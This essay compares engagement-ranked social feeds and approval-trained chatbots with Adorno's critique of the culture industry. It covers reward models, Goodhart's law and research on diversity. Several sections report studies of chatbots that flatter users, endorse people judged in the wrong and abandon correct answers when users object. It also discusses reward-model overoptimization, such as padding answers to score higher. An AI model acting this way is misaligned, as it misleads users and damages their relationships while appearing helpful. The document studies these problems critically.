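P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with the same score have a gap of 0, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and used it to rank things from paired comparisons long before chatbots existed. To fit the reward model, a training program goes through the raters' recorded choices and raises the score of each chosen answer relative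 to the rejected one, with bigger corrections where the model's prediction was further off.

The company then adjusts the chatbot to score highly, without involving the raters. Most companies penalize drifting too far from the original chatbot during this step, because optimizing for the score alone can produce strange text that happens to score well.

If that penalty is weak, the chatbot can end up almost always giving the kind of answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer to a blunt one, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, and the original chatbot gave each kind half the time. In the usual version of the method, the company maximizes the average score minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the chatbot will give the warm answer 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred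 it. If β is 0.1, it will give the warm answer 98% of the time.

*Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression*, an excerpt that Verso published from *Minima Moralia* (1951), contains a passage that sounds much like a description of a reward model. Adorno argues that the industry counterfeits its customers' reactions rather than adapting to them, and trains people in their attitudes "by behaving as if it were itself a customer". He compares film-makers to adults who give a child a dubious present while smacking their lips with the delight they hope to see. In his example, a close-up of the star seems to shout "how super!", and the audience learns from the film how to react to it.

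A reward model stands in for a customer inside the company. It approves or rejects enormous numbers of answers that no person will ever read, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers it approves. But the reward model is based on choices that real people made between real answers, and it fails by the company's own standards if it predicts those choices badly. Adorno's film-makers did not have to match real responses in this way, and could show delight that nobody had felt and wait for the audience to copy it.

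The film shows its pretended reaction to the audience in order to change the audience, whereas a training program uses the reward model's score, which customers never see, to change the chatbot. Customers may still change after months of using the chatbot, but the formula doesn't require it.

The comparison fits better in a few cases. The raters are often paid workers following the company's guidelines, so their choices are not quite those of customers. As training continues, the chatbot may produce answers unlike any that the raters compared, and the reward model still scores them, even though no one ever expressed a preference about such answers. If the company uses another language model as the judge, with written instructions on what makes a good answer, the verdict may rest on hardly any recorded choices by customers. In that case the company really is acting as if it were the customer,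 though it might be stricter than the public and prefer the blunt answer.

### Speed, detail and the individual

Feeds respond much faster than studios could. In 1940 even a leading film usually spent only a week or two in the big-city theatres, but the studio could apply what it learned from the receipts only to a later film. X keeps a set of scored posts for three minutes, then computes a new one using what the person has just done. Approval training is slower than a feed because a company has to collect comparisons and retrain the chatbot before customers notice a difference.

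The records are also far more detailed. A 1941 survey found that New Yorkers went to the cinema about 3.7 times a month, or fewer than 180 times in four years. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for the same period leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. A cinema visit showed only that somebody bought a ticket, while TikTok records which videos the person abandoned and when. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that platforms routinely run controlled tests on their users to increase engagement. Gallup could ask people whether they would like a film with another star, but he couldn't release both versions and compare ticket sales.

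Gallup sorted moviegoers by age, sex, income and region, but a studio still had to make one film for all of them. A feed can give every person a different selection, though the systems behind feeds are much better at predicting what will do well across a large group than what one person will want next. By Narayanan's figures, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the system recommends, and even on TikTok with only a little over 5%. Chatbots trained in the way described above don't try to predict what each person wants. Their reward model combines the choices of many raters into a single score, and everyone who uses the chatbot gets answers shaped by that score, including the 40% who would have preferred the blunt answer.

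## The Goodhart diagnosis of engagement and approval

The proxy U is the score a company uses to rank posts or train a chatbot, and the target V is what each post or answer is worth to the user. On the Goodhart diagnosis, U tracks V well enough in ordinary use to be a sensible guide, but the two diverge because the company selects so strongly for high U.

Charles Goodhart made his remark about British monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to several different problems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

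### Four ways for a proxy to fail

They call the simplest variant regressional. No measure is exact, so the items with the highest scores tend to be ones whose scores were raised by error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but a coach who picks on height alone should expect the team to play worse than its height suggests. Watch time has the same weakness. The video at the top of a feed may well be good, but some of its predicted minutes may come from people who fell asleep with the phone on.

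In the extremal variant, strong selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. People who watch forty minutes of cookery videos may have enjoyed them more than people who watched ten, but it doesn't follow that someone who watches for six hours enjoyed them even more. A company that has only seen ordinary evenings has no data on whether they did. The same problem arises for a chatbot when training leads it to give answers unlike any that the raters compared.

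The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long and good, so a reward model may score longer answers higher. Training a chatbot against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

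In the adversarial variant, other people exploit the measure for their own goals. Examples include publishers who wrote divisive lists because Facebook's formula gave heavy weight to comments, and people who use bots to play ambient tracks and collect the royalties. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

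It matters which Goodhart variant a company is facing, because a label for posts that fish for replies does nothing about viewers who fall asleep. According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear in order as optimization gets stronger, from regressional to adversarial. This pattern is only rough, since YouTube already had trouble with misleading thumbnails when it still ranked videos by clicks.

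### When a noisy score does harm

The regressional variant is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that U = V + E, where E is the error in the score, and that V and E are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An average item then has a V of 0. The company searches a huge catalogue and shows the user an item with a score of 4. How good should the user expect it to be?

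expected V = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2

V and E have the same distribution, and the company sees only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of the score. The item's expected V is therefore 2, which will disappoint anyone who took the 4 at face value. But a V of 2 is still better than about 98% of the catalogue, and the chance that this item is worse than average is roughly one in 400. Selecting for higher scores also helps, since an item with a score of 6 has an expected V of 3. Halving every score would prevent the disappointment, but the items would stay in the same order, so the user would see the same feed.

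Critics of engagement make the much stronger claim that optimizing it leaves people worse off. Ordinary noise can't do that, but errors that are occasionally enormous do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the target, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value. Even so, if the errors are independent of value, the top-scoring item's value only falls back towards the average, not below it.

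Selection does real harm only if the error rises as V falls. Suppose E = −2V + N, where N is independent standard normal noise. Then U = N − V, and an item with a score of 4 has an expected V of −2. The company selects as before but now picks something worse than about 98% of the catalogue. In this simple setting, the harm begins once the error rises by more than one point for each point that V falls. Whether engagement contains such an error depends on how people behave.

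### One user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it, but the guest wishes somebody would take it away.

In their model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, who share one pair of hands. The user goes through items one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, it moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide anything. Kleinberg and his co-authors call p the "moreishness" of the content.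 The expected results of a visit are:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items that follow after the user loses interest, which take time and provide no value. The reflective self can foresee this, so the user doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative.

Suppose an item is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

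| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Use nearly doubles while its value to the user falls by four-fifths. The user then quits, and anyone watching only the usage figures sees one of the most active customers leave for no apparent reason. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the pull to keep consuming, the level that maximizes use leaves the user with no net value.

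Now suppose the company leaves p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 8/9, so that its content stays interesting for longer. The user again sees nine items, but they are now worth 9 instead of 1. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell these two cases apart. Moreishness is the harmful kind of error because it raises engagement while lowering value.

In the model, content that is hard to put down isn't always bad for users. If the gripping items are also the ones the reflective self values, use and value rise together up to a point, just as a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. Maximizing engagement can also fail users who aren't acting on impulse, since a long series of instructional videos holds their attention for longer than the one short video that would have answered their question. Kleinberg and his co-authors didn't measure p for any real service, so their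 model shows how a well-meaning company could harm its users, but not that any company has.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people's use of Twitter reflected what they valued (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 US users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's ranking algorithm, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting how each author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how the tweet affected their view of each side.

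The comparison with the newest tweets accounts for the user's own choices, since somebody who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. The table gives the difference the algorithm made in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Algorithm's picks compared with the newest tweets | Difference |
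|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, as expressed by authors towards their own out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

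The last two rows bear most directly on the diagnosis. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks, so the audit doesn't support the idea that the whole feed worked against its users. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, the feed people spent longer on showed them less of what they said they wanted. The two-selves model predicts this pattern, although the audit can't show whether impulse caused it. Readers also reported feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's picks.

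Milli and colleagues made a third list for each person, of the ten tweets that person most wanted from the same twenty or so. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's list. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So a feed built on what people say they want might be more pleasant but also more one-sided. The researchers had very few tweets to choose from, though, and half of them were already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

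### Raters who prefer agreement

Approval is also a flawed proxy, though it looks safer than engagement because the company asks people for a judgement instead of watching what they do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants tested. In existing human preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Those assistants are long out of date, but the problem has continued in later models. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) records.

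The effects of sycophancy on users were much less clear until Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them experimentally in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The paper was published in *Science* in March 2026, but the figures here come from the earlier preprint. The researchers first gave 11 language models requests for personal advice, and the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was. The models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. Reddit's voters can be mistaken, but it is hard to believe that they were wrong half the time.

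The experiments had 1,604 participants. About half read a made-up quarrel and then either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. The others discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. In these live conversations, people who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Both effects were larger with the made-up quarrels. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

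In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, so we don't know how many people later failed to apologize as a result. The ratings matter most for the Goodhart diagnosis, because a company that trained on them would be training its chatbot to make people surer of themselves and less inclined to reconcile.

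Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for approval training. They consider requests in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they use the Bradley–Terry model to infer the score gap in favour of agreement from the raters' choices. If the average gap over all such pairs is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly will on average score agreement higher.

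That average can be negative even when most votes favor agreement, because a strong preference for correction in a few pairs can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40, which implies a gap of about 0.41. In the tenth pair, the false belief is so dangerous that 99 raters in 100 prefer the correction, which implies a gap of −4.6. The average gap is about −0.09, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher on average, even though agreement won 54% of the votes.

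Training then amplifies whichever kind of answer the reward favors. With gentle optimization, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With strong optimization, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The effect also depends on how mixed the original chatbot's answers were. If it almost never agreed with a particular falsehood, training has very little agreement to amplify.

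Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions with a mistaken suggestion from the user added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. They then drew several answers from a chatbot, kept the one with the highest reward, and repeated this with increasingly large sets of answers. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. This is a clear demonstration of the Goodhart diagnosis, but it also limits the charge against approval, since the truthful answers scored higher on most questions.

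*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows. It argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers can't show whether the preferred one is better or just more agreeable. But reward models trained on such choices did separate the two on most of the questions that Shapira and his co-authors tested.

It is also uncertain how much approval training is to blame. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw text predictor to the finished product. The raw models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training, however, includes learning to imitate example conversations as well as training on preferences. The study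 also found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover both. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they had been confident in as readily as uncertain ones, so a chatbot's initial confidence is evidently little protection.

### Better proxies

If the measure is at fault, the company should find a better one. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest surveys. A company could use the answers to learn whether longer visits are also better ones, or to compare how long people stayed with how long they had wanted to stay.

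Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses a survey to help rank short videos on Facebook. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. When Meta's older rules of thumb marked a video as a match, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so Meta did not have to give up engagement to get better ratings. But a video can match someone's interests perfectly even when they would rather not be watching it.

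A second group at Meta chose its survey question for a different purpose, to predict whether people would return to the platform. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions, including whether a video was worth the viewer's time. They chose to ask how likely people were to come back to the platform for more posts like it, because the answers best predicted next-day returns. In a 14-day test, ranking with these predictions improved engagement, return visits and the quality of what people saw.

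Asking people is a weaker remedy for chatbots, since approval training already consists of asking people, and Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher. Shapira and his co-authors propose changing the reward instead. The company would subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, set just high enough that training makes the chatbot no more sycophantic than it was before. They prove that this changes the chatbot's other behaviour as little as possible, but they haven't yet measured the benefit. The penalty also needs a detector that can recognize agreement with a falsehood, and a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. In a quarrel between friends, there may be no agreed answer for the detector to use.

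A company could also keep its proxy and optimize it less. *Embedded Agency* describes a method called quantilization, in which a system picks at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If scores for ordinary options are too high by at most c on average, scores for the picks will be too high by at most c/f on average, where f is the fraction kept. If c is 0.1, keeping the top tenth limits the average error to 1, while keeping the top hundredth allows up to 10. The company has to know c to calculate this limit, but it would have less need of the method if it knew how wrong its scores were.

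The best recent field test went beyond what users want and tried to improve how they feel about each other. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange Americans' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives moved compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. A third added posts that broke political stereotypes, a fourth used posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, and the last added news from reliable sources.

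Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the alternatives that added news or broke stereotypes. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage was the most promising of the five because it reduced polarization without clearly worsening users' experience.

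The result for X suggests that outsiders can rearrange a feed to make it more civil and people will stay longer. If so, platforms have not already captured all the time they could, and the choice between a healthier feed and a profitable one may be less stark than critics suppose. Some caution is needed, because Stray and colleagues found clear effects on only three of their ten main outcomes, and could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since users would have a reason to write more constructively. But users would also have a reason to write posts that the software wrongly classifies as compassionate.

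### What the diagnosis takes for granted

The Goodhart diagnosis usually rests on four assumptions, and the evidence above puts pressure on all of them.

One assumption behind the diagnosis is that harm can be counted user by user. In the two-selves model, V belongs to a single person, who gains or loses by scrolling. But when a chatbot persuades a user not to apologize to a friend, the user may feel fine while the friend suffers. Engineers can drop this assumption without giving up the diagnosis, as Stray's team did by making polarization one of its targets. They then have to decide how much worse an experience people should accept in exchange for feeling warmer towards their opponents, and Goodhart's law doesn't help with that decision.

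The diagnosis also treats the target as fixed, so it can miss shifts in users' preferences. In the two-selves model, for example, years of scrolling don't change what either self wants.

Another proposal is to find the target in people's considered judgement. Kleinberg and his co-authors count the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, and surveys depend on a similar assumption. Yet the people in Cheng's live experiment could reflect during eight rounds of conversation and a questionnaire, and they still preferred the flattering chatbot. They might plausibly have judged differently if they had also heard the other person's side of the quarrel. But that changes the target from what people say to what they would say if they knew more, and no company has a record of that.

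Finally, the diagnosis assumes that the designer wants the goal that the metric stands in for. Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as whatever the optimizer wants. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform that wants its users to be happy, in order to show that good intentions aren't enough. They do show this, but a company that wanted only return visits would build much the same feed.

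## Sameness and personalization

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers could use story ideas from a chatbot. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the stories also resembled one another more. A company that looked at each writer separately would see the improvement but miss the loss of variety, which it could detect only by comparing the stories.

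The Goodhart diagnosis also usually concerns individual users. Horkheimer and Adorno criticized the whole output of an industry, so sameness may be a problem that the diagnosis misses.

### How a hit becomes a rule

Adorno's most exact account of sameness, in *On Popular Music* (1941), concerns hit songs. He notes that the chorus lasts thirty-two bars and its melody stays within a range of an octave and one note. Hits come in fixed types, such as mother songs, nonsense songs and laments for a lost girl. Each part begins and ends on the expected harmonies, whatever happens in between, so the song always returns to something familiar.

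Adorno judges whether music is standardized by asking whether one part could be swapped for another. A theme in Beethoven's Seventh Symphony gets its character from what surrounds it and would mean little alone. The opening of a hit's chorus could be replaced by the opening of countless other choruses without anyone noticing a gap. He does not equate standardization with simplicity. He points out that Haydn's tunes are often easier to follow than "Deep Purple", and that early Viennese classical music has simpler rhythms than a stock jazz arrangement.

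In Adorno's account, songs became standardized through imitation. When one song did very well, hundreds of others copied it, and the most successful patterns became standards while publishers were still competing with one another. A few large firms then took control of promotion and enforced these standards, which Adorno calls "frozen", by refusing to back songs that broke them. He adds that writing a song was still a handicraft, and that ignoring the patterns would have cost a composer nothing extra. The pressure to conform came from the firms that decided which songs the public would hear over and over, a practice known as plugging.

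Those firms wanted a song to be like all the current hits, so that it would sell without effort, but also different enough to be remembered. Because these aims conflicted, they usually settled for a conventional tune with one trademark, such as an odd chord or an irregular rhythm. Adorno argues that listeners contribute to this too. They grow up on nursery rhymes and hymns, which teach them what sounds "natural", and they enjoy a departure only if they can hear it as a variation on that. He concedes that these preferences may have originated with the public, but mass production then turns them into rules.

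The culture industry hides the sameness of its products through pseudo-individualization. Adorno's main example is the jazz break, in which the band stops briefly and one musician fills the gap. The player has a fixed number of beats and has to arrive at a fixed chord, so although the break sounds like the freest moment in the piece, Adorno calls it a disguised form of the cadence, the stock formula that closes a phrase. Musicians soon ran out of ways to fill so few beats, and the improvisations became standard too.

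His other example is the choice listeners had in 1941 between swing bands like Benny Goodman's and "sweet" bands like Guy Lombardo's. Adorno writes that popular music "becomes a multiple-choice questionnaire", on which people cross out what they dislike and tick what they like. Their preference may be sincere, but someone else wrote the options, and the questionnaire gives them no way to choose anything else.

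The weak point in Adorno's argument is his claim that the options are fundamentally identical. He admits that listeners could quickly tell the bands apart. To call the difference superficial, he has to decide which features of music count, and he gives most weight to harmony and to how a piece develops as a whole. Someone who listens for rhythm or for the sound of a particular clarinet would hear Goodman and Lombardo as very different.

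### Songs, cars and the charts

The philosopher Bernard Gendron objected in the 1980s that songs are not standardized in the way cars are. A carmaker saves money by fitting the same part to every car, and buyers are happy to own the same model as their neighbours. A record company needs only one recording, and mass production begins after the creative work is done, when a factory can press a million identical copies. A listener who already owns a song also has no use for the same song again, so the record company, unlike the carmaker, has a reason to seek novelty.

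Adorno had conceded much of this objection when he wrote that the reasons for standard songs must be "very different" from those for standard cars. The objection is a bigger problem for the culture industry chapter, which compares film studios to Chrysler and General Motors. *On Popular Music* instead explains sameness by imitation and control of promotion. That explanation is easier to test, because sameness should increase when a few firms dominate the market and decrease when rivals break into it.

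The evidence seemed at first to support Adorno's account. In *Cycles in Symbol Production*, Peterson and Berger (1975) examined 26 years of the American music business and found that music was more alike when the market was concentrated and more varied when it was competitive. Concentration built up slowly, then gave way to a short burst of competition and diversity. The market changed before the music did, as Adorno's account requires.

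When Burnett and Lopes each repeated the analysis with data from the 1980s, they found that high concentration no longer went with sameness. In *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, Dowd (2004) compared the view that concentration always reduces diversity with the view that it does less harm when large companies leave production to many semi-independent labels and producers. The results, which covered 1940 to 1990, favoured the second view. A big company can own the distribution and still profit from variety if it lets other people find the music. Streaming services and video sites take this much further, since they distribute the work of millions of people they don't employ. The size of Spotify or YouTube is therefore not, on its own, evidence that what they carry is all alike.

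Researchers have also measured the songs themselves. *The evolution of popular music* (Mauch et al., 2015) used software to classify the harmonies and sounds of about 17,000 songs from the American singles chart between 1960 and 2010. Variety dipped in the 1980s and then recovered, with no steady decline. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà et al., 2012) used a larger collection that was not limited to hits, and found that pitch sequences became less varied and the range of sounds narrowed. Such results depend heavily on which songs and features researchers choose.

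More recently, *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody* (Hamilton and Pearce, 2024) found that the melodies of top American hits had become simpler between 1950 and 2023. Melodies can become simpler without becoming more alike, a distinction Adorno himself insisted on, so this finding supports him less than it may appear to. None of these studies measures whether a song's parts could be swapped, which was his actual test and would be hard to program. On the features that software can measure, though, the charts don't support a general claim that popular music has been growing more uniform since his day.

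### Coordinates on shared dimensions

In the mid-1990s, users of the first music recommenders rated music on a form and emailed it in, a literal version of Adorno's questionnaire. A program compared their answers with other people's and suggested CDs. Its builders assumed that taste follows patterns, so that past preferences predict future ones. This account comes from *Algorhythmen* (Waldecker, 2024), a review of a book by the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who spent time with the engineers who build these systems.

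A method called matrix factorization turns that assumption into arithmetic. The program gives each song a position on a few dimensions and gives each listener a position on the same dimensions. With two dimensions, the predicted rating is

rating = (listener's 1st number × song's 1st number) + (listener's 2nd number × song's 2nd number)

In this invented example, the numbers in brackets are the positions, and the rest are ratings from 0 to 5.

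| Listener | Ballad (2, 0) | Dance track (0, 2) | Slow dance tune (1, 1) | Film theme (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dev (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose Dev has rated only the ballad and the dance track. The ballad is worth 2 on the first dimension and 0 on the second, so Dev's rating of 4 implies a first number of 2. In the same way, Dev's rating of 2 for the dance track implies a second number of 1. The program can now predict that Dev will give the film theme (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5, so it recommends that song. Nobody tells the program what the dimensions mean. It starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the predictions fit the ratings it already has.

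A million listeners and 100,000 songs make 100 billion possible ratings. A model that describes each listener and each song with fifty numbers can estimate all of these ratings from only 55 million numbers.

Now suppose Eve joins. She gives the ballad a 4 and the dance track a 0, but she loves accordions, and the slow dance tune has one, so she gives it a 5. The slow dance tune lies halfway between the other two, so the model must predict that each listener will rate it at the average of those two, which for Eve is 2. No pair of numbers can produce all three of her ratings, and the program will treat her love of accordions as error. A third dimension could capture it, but the program has a limited number of dimensions and uses them for whatever reduces the total error most, so the first tastes it leaves out are those that few people share.

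Eve's profile may be a case of pseudo-individualization. It differs from everyone else's, but it is made entirely from dimensions that other people's ratings determined, much like the questionnaire. Shared dimensions don't necessarily make the differences fake, though, because any comparison between people needs a shared scale. Everyone's address can be given in the same system of latitude and longitude, and the addresses are still really different. The number of possible profiles doesn't settle the question either. Fifty dimensions with only two settings each would give more than a quadrillion combinations, but Horkheimer and Adorno had already compared mass-produced personality to locks that all differ slightly.

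A better test would be to give people recommendations made for a stranger, without telling them, and see whether they like their own better. If they do, the profile reflects something real about them, even if crudely. If they can't tell the difference, "made for you" is pseudo-individualization in Adorno's sense. The factorization is an ordinary statistical summary in either case, but the company's description of the result may be false, as when a "personal" playlist draws heavily on what is already popular, which was Expósito Reyes's complaint about Spotify.

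Waldecker reports that the engineers Seaver studied adjust the system when its recommendations shrink to a few genres or artists, and check the results by listening, so they do not simply trust their own averages. They also sort the public into only two groups, "lean-forward" listeners, who look for music, and "lean-back" listeners, who listen passively. Yet they also assume that one person wants different music at different times, so someone who logs on from a university network at a certain hour may get music for studying.

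### Narrower listeners, a wider audience

What each person consumes can become more diverse while what the public consumes becomes less so, or the reverse. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the diversity of what one user consumes, the diversity of users who consume one item, and the diversity of consumption overall. For example, if four people each listen to a different genre and a recommender leads them all to switch to the same two popular genres, each person hears two genres instead of one, but the group as a whole hears two instead of four.

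An early simulation, by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt in 2018, suggested that recommenders might push towards this kind of sameness. Its users chose partly from what a system recommended, and the system learned from those choices. The system treated choices shaped by its own suggestions as evidence of taste. Similar users became more alike in what they consumed than they would have been under an ideal recommender, and they got no extra benefit from it. The simulation showed that this feedback loop could homogenize people in principle, but it couldn't show how strong the effect is in practice, because the programmers decide how simulated users behave.

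*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that listeners heard a narrower range of music when they followed recommendations than when they chose for themselves. It also found that listeners whose range grew over time were relying less on recommendations. The study compared listening habits, so people may follow recommendations on days when they already want a narrower range of music.

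*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports a randomized experiment on Spotify that gave some users personalized podcast recommendations and others the most popular podcasts. Personalization led people to listen more, but each person heard a narrower range of podcasts. The range across the whole group widened, because different people settled into different niches.

That is nearly the opposite of a culture industry that gives everybody the same thing, and closer to the chapter's other claim, that the industry sorts customers into types and supplies each type. The TikTok study that Mao cites and the streaming analysis that Hesmondhalgh cites both concern individual users, so neither shows whether the public is converging. Researchers have evidence of both narrowing and broadening for individuals, but rather little evidence that the public is converging.

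An engineer could use Goodhart's law to anticipate the narrowing of each person's listening, if variety is part of what a listener would want on reflection and the number of streams doesn't capture it. But the engineer couldn't anticipate the widening of the whole group's listening this way, and would have to add up everyone's plays to find it.

### The same river from every model

Chatbots are more likely to produce sameness, because a company trains one model on a single score and serves it to everyone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. The requests had no correct answer, such as one for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

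To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity score is 1 for lists that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called time a river.

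Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked what those similarity scores should be compared with. Jiang compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and a good deal of vocabulary. Schaeffer's team therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Among ordinary pairs of answers in Jiang's data, generated under a setting meant to increase variety, 61% scored above 0.8. A good part of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request, but some remains, since ordinary pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

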